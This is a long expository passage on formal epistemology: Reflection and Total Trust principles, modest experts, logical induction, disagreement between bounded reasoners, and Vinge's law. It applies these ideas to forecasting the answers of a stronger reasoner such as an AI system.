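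Their simplest case has two possibilities, *a* and *b*, and evidence so ambiguous that even a rational person can't be sure what it supports. If *a* is true, the rational credence in *a* is 0.7. If *b* is true, the rational credence in *a* is 0.4. For example, a witness might be either honest (*a*) or lying (*b*). Her manner supports a little more confidence in her honesty if she is honest, but the difference is hard to read. The expert is whoever reads her manner correctly. If she is honest, the expert has a credence of 0.7 that she is honest and 0.3 that she is lying. But if she were lying, the rational credence in her honesty would be 0.4, so the expert also has a credence of 0.3 that 0.7 is not the rational credence.

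No forecaster can satisfy Reflection towards this expert while leaving both possibilities open. Suppose the expert's credence in *a* is 0.7. That happens only if *a* is true, so the forecaster should be certain of *a*, but Reflection requires her credence to be 0.7. The same conflict arises with any modest expert, because a forecaster who supposes that the expert has particular credences is then certain that those are the expert's credences, while the expert who holds them is not.

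*New Reflection* is the usual repair. Dorst and colleagues trace it to several papers, the earliest of which include Hall (1994), in *Correcting the guide to objective chance*:

π(*q* | P = ρ) = ρ(*q* | P = ρ)

When the forecaster supposes that the expert has certain credences, it adopts the ones the expert would have after learning that those credences are its own. This is the same idea as the guru formula, with "these credences are the expert's" as the missing information. In the witness example, an expert at 0.7 who learned that 0.7 was the correct credence would infer that the witness was honest and move to 1, so the forecaster's and the expert's credences agree.

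The principle was developed partly for chance, because on some theories the chances are modest. On those theories, Lewis's principle needs the same amendment, and Hall argues that this is a much less serious problem for them than philosophers had supposed.

New Reflection permits far too much. In an example that Dorst and colleagues use against it, the expert's credence in *a* is 0.2 if *a* is true and 0.8 if *b* is true, so the expert gives the truth only 0.2 either way. A forecaster whose credence in *a* is 0.5 knows this, so she knows that she is closer to the truth than the expert is. If the expert bet for her at even odds, it would back the wrong side every time. But she still satisfies New Reflection. If she supposes that the expert's credence in *a* is 0.2, she becomes certain of *a*, and so would the expert if it learned that the expert's credence was 0.2.

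The forecaster in this example also passes the test of expected credence. She expects the expert's credence in *a* to average 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is her own credence. So if someone's credence matches what she expects another person's to be, that does not show that she regards that person as worth following.

New Reflection is especially unhelpful for forecasting. It constrains only what she thinks about the credences the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. Predicting the target's answer requires an estimate of its actual credences, which New Reflection barely constrains.

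### Trust and Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues get round the problem by using inequalities. The basic version, from an earlier paper by Dorst alone, is *Simple Trust*:

π(*q* | P(*q*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

On the supposition that the expert is at least 70% confident in *q*, the forecaster should be at least 70% confident too. A modest expert can satisfy this principle because it allows the forecaster to be more confident than the expert. In the witness example, learning that the expert is at least 70% confident makes her certain. The principle also limits her confidence from above, because being confident that *q* is false is the same as doubting *q*. On the supposition that the expert is at most 40% confident in *q*, she must be at most 40% confident too.

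The expert who always assigns credence 0.2 to the truth fails, because if its credence in *a* is at least 0.8, then *a* is certainly false.

Simple Trust also requires the forecaster's own credence to lie within the range of credences she thinks the expert might have. With the witness, she is already sure that the expert's credence is at least 0.4 and at most 0.7, so hers must be too. Any credence in that range meets this requirement.

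Dorst's next version, *Trust*, extends the rule to conditional probabilities:

π(*q* | *p* ∧ [P(*q* | *p*) ≥ *t*]) ≥ *t*

That is, she supposes both that *p* is true and that the expert is confident of *q* given *p*. Dorst conjectured that Trust was equivalent to being willing to let the expert make any decision. Two of his later co-authors found a counterexample with the help of a computer. It has three possibilities:

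| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's credences if 1 is true | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's credences if 2 is true | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Expert's credences if 3 is true | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a bet | +29 | −3 | −13 |

The forecaster satisfies Trust towards this expert. Whichever possibility is true, the expert will expect to gain from the bet, by 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, so the forecaster knows that it will accept. But by her own credences she expects to lose 0.26, so she would rather decline. A forecaster can therefore defer to an expert on every yes-or-no claim, even conditionally, without deferring on a quantity with more than two possible values.

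The final version covers such quantities. For Dorst and colleagues, a forecaster *totally trusts* an expert if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

Eπ(*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Here Eπ(*X*) is the forecaster's estimate of *X*, meaning its expectation under her credences, and E(*X*) is the expert's estimate, whatever it is. Total Trust requires her estimate, given that the expert's is at least *t*, to be at least *t* too. Simple Trust is the special case in which *X* is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. Total Trust fails in the counterexample because she is certain that the expert's estimate of the bet is at least 0.3, but her own is −0.26.

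A person can defer completely to an expert without matching every feature of the expert's opinion. Suppose she learns only that the expert knows whether a painting is genuine. The expert's probability that it is genuine is then either 0 or 1, but hers can remain in between because she hasn't learned which.

### Decisions and accuracy

Total Trust looks technical, but Dorst and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to two much more familiar attitudes.

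One account of deference is about decisions. A forecaster *values* an expert if, for every decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's credences determine the choice as by choosing for herself. The choice combines the expert's credences with the forecaster's own payoffs.

Suppose an expert's credence in *a* is 0.9 if *a* is true and 0.2 if it is false, and a forecaster's credence is 0.5. Somebody offers the forecaster a ticket that pays $100 if *a* is true. At a price of $60, she would decline. The expert would buy the ticket if *a* is true and decline it if *a* is false, so letting the expert decide is worth 0.5 × $40 = $20 to her. At $10 both would buy, and at $95 neither would. Keeping the decision never gives her a higher expected payoff, whatever the price.

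Valuing an expert requires Total Trust. Suppose Total Trust fails for some quantity *X*. Then there is a number *t* such that, when the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, the forecaster expects *X* to be worth less than *t*. If the expert is given a choice between *X* and a fixed sum very slightly below *t*, the expert will choose *X* in exactly the cases where the forecaster expects it to be worth less than the fixed sum. The forecaster would therefore rather take the fixed sum herself than let the expert choose. The proof in the other direction is longer.

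The other attitude is about accuracy. A forecaster totally trusts an expert exactly when she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own under every proper scoring rule, with the rules extended from probabilities to estimates of quantities. Levinstein showed in 2019 that, for a single yes-or-no claim, expecting the expert to be at least as accurate is equivalent to Simple Trust.

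A better quadratic score isn't enough reason to let an expert make every decision. In another of the paper's examples, the forecaster gives three possibilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The expert gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0 if either of the first two is true, and agrees with her if the third is true. On the claim that the first possibility is true, she expects a quadratic score of 0.165 for the expert and 0.24 for herself, and lower is better. She expects the expert to do at least as well as her on every other claim too. But when the expert says 0.9, her own credence should be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the $100 ticket cost $85, she wouldn't want the expert to decide whether to buy it. The quadratic rule in effect averages over all possible prices, so the expert's advantage at most of them outweighs the loss at this one. A better score is still good evidence that someone's probabilities are more useful overall.

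Dorst and colleagues proved the accuracy result one quantity at a time. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a direct proof for a person's opinions as a whole, using Jason Konek's measure of inaccuracy. This measure treats a set of credences as a list of the bets that would look acceptable to someone who held them. The list can include bets that lose and omit bets that pay. The inaccuracy score adds up the resulting losses and missed winnings over all possible bets, using a weighting that gives every region of bets some weight.

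Molinari proves that a forecaster totally trusts an expert exactly when she expects the expert to be at least as accurate as herself on every score of this kind. The key step is that if Total Trust fails for one bet, it also fails for a whole region of similar bets. On a score that puts enough weight on that region, she expects to be more accurate than the expert. The proof also makes it less surprising that good decisions and accurate opinions lead to the same principle, since this measure of accuracy is built out of decisions about bets.

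### When a self-doubting expert deserves it

Some modest experts can't be totally trusted, whatever credences the person deferring has. Dorst and colleagues give an exact test for total trust. A *candidate* is any set of credences that might turn out to be the expert's. First, each candidate's credences must be an average of the credences it would have if it learned that it was the expert and the actual credences of the other candidates it takes seriously. Second, the credences of the person deferring must be an average of the candidates' credences.

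Their example can be recast as a detective case with three suspects, where the expert is whoever reads the evidence correctly. If suspect 1 or suspect 3 is guilty, the correct credences are 0.5 for the guilty suspect and 0.25 for each of the others. If suspect 2 is guilty, the correct credence in suspect 2 is 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is divided between suspects 1 and 3.

If she splits that remaining half between suspects 1 and 3 in the ratio 5 to 3, a person who thinks all three suspects are equally likely can totally trust the expert, but if she splits it 3 to 1, nobody who considers all three possible can totally trust the expert. Even the candidate most inclined to blame suspect 1 thinks suspect 1 is only twice as likely as suspect 3, so no average of the candidates could reach 3 to 1.

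A bet can exploit this fault. It pays 5 if suspect 1 is guilty, loses 1 if suspect 2 is guilty, and loses 10 if suspect 3 is guilty. Only the 3-to-1 detective would accept it, and she is the expert only when suspect 2 is guilty, in which case the bet loses 1.

So an expert's doubts about itself should move it only towards what it would think if it were one of the other candidates. Nobody can totally trust an expert that is certain of something but unsure whether the expert is certain of it.

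### One question or all of them

All of these principles describe complete deference, which is rarely sensible towards a person. Elga would follow his weather forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had lost her mind. Anyone who sees even a small chance that an adviser will give such an answer, and would reject it, fails Total Trust as well as Reflection. Elga adds that people should also not be certain of their own ability to recognise good advisers. Deciding how far to follow a partly trusted adviser is a separate problem, which involves weighing her view against one's own.

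A more modest aim is to defer completely on some questions and not on others. Dorst and colleagues show that this makes a difference even when the expert has no self-doubt. In their example, four possibilities are equally likely, and the question is whether one of the first two is true. The expert gives this a probability of 1 in the first case, 0.6 in the second and third, and 0 in the fourth. When he says 0.6, the claim is true only half the time, so the forecaster shouldn't adopt his number, and Reflection fails for this question.

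She should still let him decide any bet on the claim. If he would buy a ticket when his probability is 0.6, he would also buy it when his probability is 1, and across those cases together the claim is true two-thirds of the time. A bet at a price fixed in advance can't single out the cases in which he says exactly 0.6. Alice was worth deferring to for the same reason, even though her 75% was somewhat overconfident.

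The forecaster's own credence in the claim is 0.5, while the expert's will average (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 4 = 0.55. She can therefore defer to him on this question and still expect his credence to be slightly higher than hers.

Total Trust on a single question is equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate on it, because the original accuracy theorem applies to one quantity at a time. Dorst and colleagues conjectured that this kind of trust is also equivalent to handing the expert every decision that depends only on that question. They proved one direction, that handing over those decisions implies Total Trust on the question.

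### Predicting a target that may doubt itself

Whether self-doubt matters to a forecast depends on how the question describes the target. Suppose the question is what credence a particular AI system will report on a certain date. The system may have many doubts about its own reasoning, but if it can tell what its credence is, the number already includes those doubts, and the system isn't modest in the technical sense. A forecaster who defers to it on everything must therefore satisfy Reflection, so her expectation of its answer must equal her own credence.

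If the question asks what a careful and well-informed evaluator would conclude, every candidate for that role may be uncertain whether it fits the description. The same difficulty arises when the question names a particular system, if that system can't reliably identify its own credences.

If the target is modest, the forecaster's expectation of the target's credence can differ from her own credence, even under total trust. The table compares a forecaster whose credence is 0.5 with the three experts who had only two possibilities to consider.

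| Expert's credence in *a* if *a* is true | Expert's credence in *a* if *a* is false | Forecaster's expectation of the expert's credence | Does she totally trust the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | No |

The credence she expects the expert to have matches her own only for the expert she should ignore. The expert in the second row has a credence of 0.9 in *a* when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, so she expects a credence of 0.55, which is 0.05 higher than hers. She has no reason to move to 0.55, because the expert's answer would tell her whether *a* is true, and she thinks *a* is equally likely to be true or false.

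The gap can be larger. In the witness case, a forecaster can totally trust the expert with any credence in the witness's honesty from 0.4 to 0.7. At 0.4 she should expect the expert's credence to average 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52, and at 0.7 she should expect 0.61. Her own credence matches the average she expects only if it is about 0.57. Otherwise, she should expect the expert's credence to average closer to 0.57 than her own, without treating that as a reason to change her credence.

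If a scheme uses the quadratic rule to score her against the target's answer, she does best to report 0.52 when she thinks the probability that the witness is honest is 0.4. Readers would be mistaken to take the 0.52 as her opinion of the witness, or to accept the target's eventual answer without adjusting it. If that answer is 0.7, anyone who knows how this target's doubts work should be certain that the witness is honest.

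## Does it matter if the reasoner has thought more rather than seen more?

The specialist in the medical example had a test result that the family doctor lacked. Some targets start with exactly the same evidence as the forecaster but can draw more conclusions from it, because they think for longer, make fewer mistakes or have a faster computer.

Suppose a computer prints a random odd 100-digit number, and a forecaster wonders whether it is prime. About 0.9% of such numbers are, so 0.009 is a sensible credence. A standard computer test will move her credence almost to 0 or almost to 1 in a fraction of a second, though she learns nothing new about the world, since she could already see all the digits. If she tests many such numbers, her credences afterward will still average about 0.009, just as the specialist's possible credences averaged 0.30.

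Partial thinking follows the same pattern. If she only checks whether 3, 5 or 7 divides the number, she will find a divisor 54% of the time, and her credence will drop to 0. Otherwise it will rise to about 1.9%. The average is again about 0.9%. By the measure used for the specialist, *p*(1 − *p*), these three checks remove only about 1% of her uncertainty on average, while the full test removes nearly all of it.

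So the doctor's rule, that a forecaster's expectation of the target's credence should equal her own credence, also seems to hold when the target has thought more rather than seen more, though its proof is harder to extend to that case.

### A gap in probability theory

The standard rules of probability leave no room for uncertainty about logic or arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a truth of arithmetic follows from anything. A claim can't be more probable than something that follows from it. So if the digit is a 7, a person who obeys the rules must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

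Before the computer prints the 100-digit number, the forecaster doesn't know which one it will be, and on the standard theory her credence should be 0.9%. Once she reads the digits, her credence should go straight to 0 or 1, so running the test can't change it. This is strange, because a real person's credence hardly changes until she runs the test.

The proof in the doctor's case added up the different things that the target might learn. Here only one test result is logically possible, and the forecaster doesn't know which. Her 0.9% comes from treating the number as a typical member of a large class, and her credences after testing average 0.9% because that happens to be the true frequency in the class. If she had guessed 5%, they would still have averaged 0.9%, and anyone who knew more about primes could have predicted that testing would usually lower her credences by more than it should.

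### Relaxing the rules

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that what the rules require of a person should depend on what she knows. She must be certain of a logical truth once she knows that it is one, but until then she may treat its negation as possible. He applied the idea to the argument that anyone who breaks the rules will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Someone might pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if a particular number is prime. If the number isn't prime, she is certain to lose, but buying the ticket isn't foolish if neither she nor the seller can tell.

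Hacking's proposal permits a credence of 0.9%, but it also permits 5% and 60%. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, relaxing the rules until someone finds a proof leaves open what her credences should be before then. The proposal therefore doesn't determine how they should compare with the credences of someone who has thought further.

The statistician I. J. Good used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thinking alone, and he applied the idea to chess computers. The rules and the position on the board already determine the result of perfect play. A program that looks further ahead gains no new evidence, but its estimate of White's chances can still change.

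Sometimes an observer can predict which way more thinking will move an estimate. A crude chess program that stops calculating just after it captures a queen will overlook the recapture, so anyone who knows this can expect a deeper search to lower its estimate of its position. A better program would not have this flaw, and its estimates would change in ways nobody could easily predict. Good's idea describes the kind of probability that a theory of thinking needs, but the theory also has to explain how to find probabilities without predictable errors.

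### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tackled this problem by treating credences as prices. Each claim in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's credence on day *n* is the price at which it will buy or sell a share that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one.

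A *logical inductor* is any sequence of such prices that no fast trading strategy can exploit. A strategy is fast if the time needed to compute its trades for day *n* grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. It exploits the prices if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition by simulating an economy of traders and searching each day for prices at which they can gain almost nothing.

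If a simple program produces a sequence of true claims, the condition forces their prices to approach $1 long before the claims are proved. Suppose the program produces one claim a day, and each takes years to prove. If the prices stayed well below $1, a trader could buy each claim, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones. Where no fast method can find a pattern, the prices approach the frequency with which such claims are true. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, for example, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

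A version of the doctor's rule then follows:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))

Here φₙ is the *n*th claim on a list that a fast program can generate, and Pₙ and Eₙ are the inductor's credences and expectations on day *n*. A fixed rule determines the later day *m* from *n*. The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows. So in the long run, the inductor doesn't expect more thinking to move its credence in either direction on average.

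A reasoner can satisfy the equation without trusting its later self. *A Formal Approach* describes a reasoner that has credence 0.5 in a claim and is sure it will later work out the truth and react insanely. It expects its credence to go to 0 if the claim is true and to 1 if it is false. Its expected later credence is therefore 0.5, as the equation requires. The expert in the previous section who always gave the truth a probability of 0.2 was a milder case of the same problem.

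A natural way to express trust is

Pₙ(φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

where ≳ means "at least, apart from a difference that shrinks to zero". This is almost the same as Simple Trust with one's later self as the expert. It fails for sentences about the later self's own credences. Take the sentence "On day *m*, my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5." On the supposition that the later credence is above 0.5, the sentence is false, so the present credence should be 0. Somebody who knows exactly what the later self thinks can do better than the later self on this one sentence. Modest experts caused a similar difficulty.

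The actual theorem avoids the problem by blurring the condition slightly:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*)) ≳ *p* × Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*))

The quantity 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later credence doesn't exceed *p*, rises steadily to 1 over a small margin above *p*, and is 1 beyond that margin. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives something very close to the simpler formula. The inductor's current credence in a claim, conditional on its later credence exceeding 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current unconditional credence is low.

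These are the closest results to a theory of predicting someone who has merely thought more, but they help a forecaster very little. They hold only in the long run, over an endless list of claims, so they guarantee nothing about a particular number on a particular day. The algorithm needs a huge amount of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The guarantees also cover only mistakes that a fast trading strategy could exploit. The later self is the same algorithm after more days of work, while a forecaster usually wants to predict a different reasoner with different methods.

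### Disagreement between people who make mistakes

*For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), by Robin Hanson, is about two reasoners who both make mistakes. Hanson's 2002 theorem about foreseeable disagreement and Aumann's theorem about known disagreement both assume that everyone calculates perfectly. A "Bayesian wannabe" would like to calculate perfectly but lacks the computing power.

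Hanson explains the model in his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, which contains an earlier version of the work. A wannabe's estimate is the estimate a perfect reasoner would reach from the same information, plus an error. The error can vary between situations in almost any way. Her *bias* over a set of situations is her average error across them.

In a simplified example of the argument, two engineers with a common prior estimate what a bridge will cost, and it is common knowledge that her estimate is $2 million higher than his. Across all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open, the estimates she would make without errors have the same average as those he would make, for the reason given in the proof of the 2002 theorem. Her average error across those situations must therefore be $2 million higher than his.

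If each thinks their own average error is zero, she has to believe that he underestimates by $2 million on average, and he has to believe that she overestimates by the same amount. They therefore disagree about his average error by as much as they disagree about the bridge. Hanson's theorem allows all of this to be approximate, requiring only that the two come close to common knowledge, think themselves roughly unbiased, and notice a few simple consequences of the fact that they make mistakes.

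An average error is the same number in every situation in the set, so neither engineer's private information about the bridge is relevant to it. Someone with enough computing power could work it out without that information. Hanson therefore concludes that the disagreement fundamentally comes from differences in how the two calculate, or from different priors if they don't really share one, rather than from differences in information.

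In one of Hanson's examples, two people estimate the value of a gold coin. They agree on its height, its radius and the price of gold by volume, but they use different values of π. If one used 3.1 and the other 3.2, their answers would differ by about 3%, and further measurements of the coin wouldn't reduce the difference. Hanson leaves open whether it can be rational to keep disagreeing in such a case, since each person's method might suit the equipment she has.

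This limits how a forecaster can justify publicly expecting a more capable reasoner to disagree with her. The geologist could expect her colleague to be less confident of oil because her survey was private. Once the forecaster and the reasoner openly acknowledge that they disagree, the forecaster has to attribute the disagreement to a bias in one of them or to different priors. If she also believes the reasoner is the less biased of the two, she has a reason to change her own estimate.

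Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, give another reason to listen to someone who has no extra information. A person's estimate depends partly on her "mental context", such as the assumptions she chose and what she was thinking about recently. If she doesn't know which context is most reliable, she should prefer an average over many of them. Another person's estimate helps improve that average because it comes from a different context. Cowen and Hanson suspect that most real disagreements persist because people start out believing that they reason better than others, even though they disapprove of that attitude in everyone else.

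### How much work agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Scott Aaronson started with the conjecture that people fail to agree simply because it would take too long, and found that this was mostly wrong.

He considers two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. To come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Coming within 0.1 with 90% probability, for example, takes on the order of 1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages. Each message can be as short as two bits. The bound doesn't depend on how much either person knows, although telling each other everything could take far longer.

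One of his examples shows how strange ideal conversations would look. Bob says there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%, not the 10% or 15% we might expect him to offer out of politeness, because he will then have her estimate as well as his own information.

These people still calculate perfectly, so Aaronson also considers people with limited computing power. They estimate by random sampling and add noise to their messages to hide small errors. He requires their conversation to be almost indistinguishable from one between perfect Bayesians, even to a referee who has unlimited computing power and knows their information. Without a requirement like this, they could "agree" immediately by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/2.

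The computation they need doesn't grow with how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1. Aaronson acknowledges that the procedure isn't practical but expects that it can be improved.

Aaronson's result also assumes away much of what makes a better thinker hard to predict. It assumes that the two people share a prior, have some knowledge of how each other's information is structured, and have two ready-made procedures. One draws random samples of the situations that either person's initial information leaves open. The other calculates the quantity in question for any situation. If the question were whether the 100-digit number is prime, the second procedure would be the primality test itself. So Aaronson shows that people with different information can agree with little effort, but not how someone who can't do a calculation could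 predict its result. Their estimates could also agree and be inaccurate, since he measures only how close they are to each other.

### Deferring to the credence one ought to have

A forecaster's target might be the credence that her own evidence supports, rather than the opinion of a particular person or machine. *Rational Reflection* (Christensen 2010) begins with the thought that a person can't rationally believe something while also rationally believing that this belief is irrational. The corresponding principle for credences, also called Rational Reflection, is that one's credence in a claim should be *x* on the supposition that the rational credence in it is *x*. One thus defers to whatever opinion is rational on one's own evidence, as one would to an expert.

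In mathematics, the principle is easy to satisfy if "rational" means ideally rational. The ideal credence that a number is prime is 1 if it is prime and 0 if it isn't, so the forecaster's expectation of the ideal credence equals her own credence that the number is prime.

With ordinary claims, the principle runs into the problem of modest experts. The standard example is a clock with no markings. Suppose someone glances at it, and her eyesight is limited, so wherever the minute hand points, she should divide her credence equally among that minute and the two next to it. If the hand is at 20, her credence in the claim that it is at 19 or 21 should be 2/3. If the hand were anywhere else, the rational credence in that claim would be at most 1/3. So on the supposition that the rational credence is 2/3, the hand must be at 20 and the claim must be false. Rational Reflection requires a credence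 of 2/3 in the claim on that supposition, when it should be 0.

Her expectation of the rational credence is (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3) = 4/9, or about 0.44. She has exactly the credence she ought to have, 0.67, but should still expect the rational credence to be lower. Elga's repair, *New Rational Reflection*, applies New Reflection to this expert. Christensen later argues in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* that there are good reasons to doubt even this version.

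What a person ought to think can differ from what she has reason to think about her own thinking. Timothy Williamson discusses an examinee who believes he is only guessing at the answers to history questions, but whose answers are right because of lessons he has completely forgotten. Suppose that, on his evidence, it is extremely improbable that he ever had the lessons. Some philosophers would say that even then he knows the answers.

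In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen defines *higher-order evidence* as evidence that affects what to think about a claim by indicating how reliable one's thinking about it is. For example, someone who learns they are short of sleep has good reason to be less sure of a factorization they did by hand, even though their lack of sleep has nothing to do with whether the number is prime.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that doubts of this kind about logic make sense only for people who aren't ideal reasoners. If you have a subtly faulty proof that a claim is false and don't notice the mistake, you should be fairly confident that the claim is false, even if your evidence logically guarantees that it is true. An ideal reasoner would notice the mistake and have no doubt. That seems a good reason not to copy the ideal reasoner's certainty. Someone who knows that the ideal credence is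 either 0 or 1, but can't tell which, does much better with a credence of 0.009 than by picking 0 or 1.

### When one's own credence is a good prediction

The doctor's rule follows when the forecaster and the target have a common prior, both update correctly, and the target has all the forecaster's evidence and more. When the target has only thought more, the rule also depends on whether the forecaster has corrected for her known biases. If she knows her first impressions tend to be too high, she should lower her credence now. Once she has corrected for every bias she knows of, she has no reason to expect further thought to raise or lower her credence on average.

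Other people who use her credence to predict the target's answer need evidence that she really is unbiased. She may have a bias she hasn't noticed, such as the drift that He, Shirado and colleagues found in language models' beliefs. For primes, people who rely on her credences can check for bias by testing a few thousand numbers and comparing the results with them.

A track record can also correct a forecaster who is nearly certain. Suppose a mathematics student has checked a proof and feels 99.9% sure that it is sound. If one in fifty of the proofs she felt this sure about turned out to have a mistake, she should expect a perfect checker's credence to average about 98%, and she should lower her own to match. She has no comparable record for a question unlike any she has answered before.

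Some of her predictions hold even if she is biased. If the target can settle the question, its credence will end up near 0 or 1, however poor her own estimate was. Her bias affects only how likely she thinks each answer is. She can also defer to the target's answer once she hears it, provided the target's thinking includes everything useful in hers.

That last condition can fail because someone who has thought for longer may still have missed a shortcut. Suppose a target is looking for divisors of 8,051 and has ruled out every number up to 50. It should now be about 80% confident that 8,051 is prime. A forecaster who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and so equals 83 × 97, knows it isn't prime. She should still predict that the target will say 80%, just as the geologist should predict that her colleague's answer won't take her survey into account. If the forecaster shows the target the factorization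 first, she should predict 0%.

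## Can a weaker reasoner predict a stronger one's answers?

The forecaster who noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7² could predict the target's answer because the target had missed something she had seen. If the target notices everything she does, she has less basis for a prediction. The novelist Vernor Vinge faced a version of this problem when he tried to write about a character with artificially increased intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

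Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, generalises the point as *Vinge's law*, the principle that nobody can predict exactly what someone smarter will do, because anyone who could would be just as smart.

### Vinge's law, step by step

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. If you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position, you could make that move yourself and play as well as it does. Since you don't play that well, you can't predict all of its moves.

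The argument assumes that the prediction comes from your own thinking. Someone with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer can predict Deep Blue's moves by running it, even if she plays chess badly. The argument also assumes that the machine can play better than the person predicting it. People already know how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can outplay them at it.

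A player much weaker than Deep Blue would mispredict some of its moves but could still predict most of them. If you had a 98% chance of matching each of Deep Blue's moves, independently, you would match all forty moves of a typical game about 45% of the time. In the other games you would depart from its play at least once, and one bad move can lose a game.

For yes-or-no questions, we can work out how much the law rules out. Let *r* be the share of questions that the target answers correctly, *a* the best share that the forecaster could manage herself, and *m* the share of the target's answers that she predicts correctly. If she adopted her predictions as her own answers, she would be wrong at most when she had mispredicted the target or the target was wrong. Her accuracy would therefore be at least *m* + *r* − 1. This can't exceed *a*, so

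*m* ≤ *a* + (1 − *r*)

Vinge's law is the case where *m* = 1. A forecaster who correctly predicts every one of the target's answers must herself be able to do at least as well as the target. If she can get 75% of the questions right and the target gets 95%, she can predict at most 80% of the target's answers. She reaches that limit by predicting that the target will answer as she would, provided the target goes wrong only on questions that she also gets wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the same method succeeds 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% of the time.

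When the target is never wrong, the limit is *a*, and predicting the target's answers is exactly as hard as answering the questions. Someone who can answer 75% of the questions correctly can therefore predict 75% of the target's answers. The law also doesn't prevent her from being calibrated, which takes no skill. As Arbital points out, if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, giving each a 5% probability is a perfectly calibrated forecast.

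### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Results can be much easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky could guess either player's next move only by looking for the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both players in the same position. His belief that Kasparov was the better player was still meaningful, because it led him to expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city can be confident of arriving even though she can't predict any of the turns.

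One reader replied that this was unremarkable. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, and we can predict the temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The airport case seems to have the same explanation. We can predict the result because the driver picks whichever turns will bring it about. Another reader compared Kasparov to a pinball machine, where we know the ball will end up in the hole. But we can work out where the ball will probably end up from the chances of each bounce, whereas the chances we would give to each move in Kasparov's game aren't enough to predict the result.

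Arbital shows why by imagining a second player, *RandomBlue*. On every turn, you write down your probabilities for Deep Blue's next move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. In any position, you therefore consider a given move equally likely from either player. But you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

A simplified game shows how both can be true. Suppose a game depends on ten positions, each with two plausible moves, one sound and one losing. You can't tell which is which, so you give each a 50% chance of being played. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin each time, so its chance of finding all ten sound moves is 1 in 1,024. You believe Deep Blue will nearly always find the sound move. You assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but your probability that a move is sound, given that the program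 played it, is close to 1 for Deep Blue and 0.5 for RandomBlue.

The comparison depends on logical uncertainty, because someone who could calculate everything would know which moves were sound and would never give Deep Blue's two options 50% each.

You should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realize, so you should lower your estimate of your own chances. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one, and you should raise your estimate. Kasparov reacted in the first way in 1997. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) recounts that he saw "a very human sense of danger" when Deep Blue turned down a large short-term advantage.

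When the stronger reasoner answers questions instead of playing chess, the corresponding forecast is that its answer will be right. Most people are nearly certain that a calculator will multiply two eight-digit numbers correctly, without knowing what the product will be. Forecasting that an answer will be right is informative if events will later settle the question. But Gooen wanted to leave questions for an AGI because nothing else would settle them. If the AGI's answer is the standard, predicting that it will be right is uninformative, so the forecaster has to predict the answer itself.

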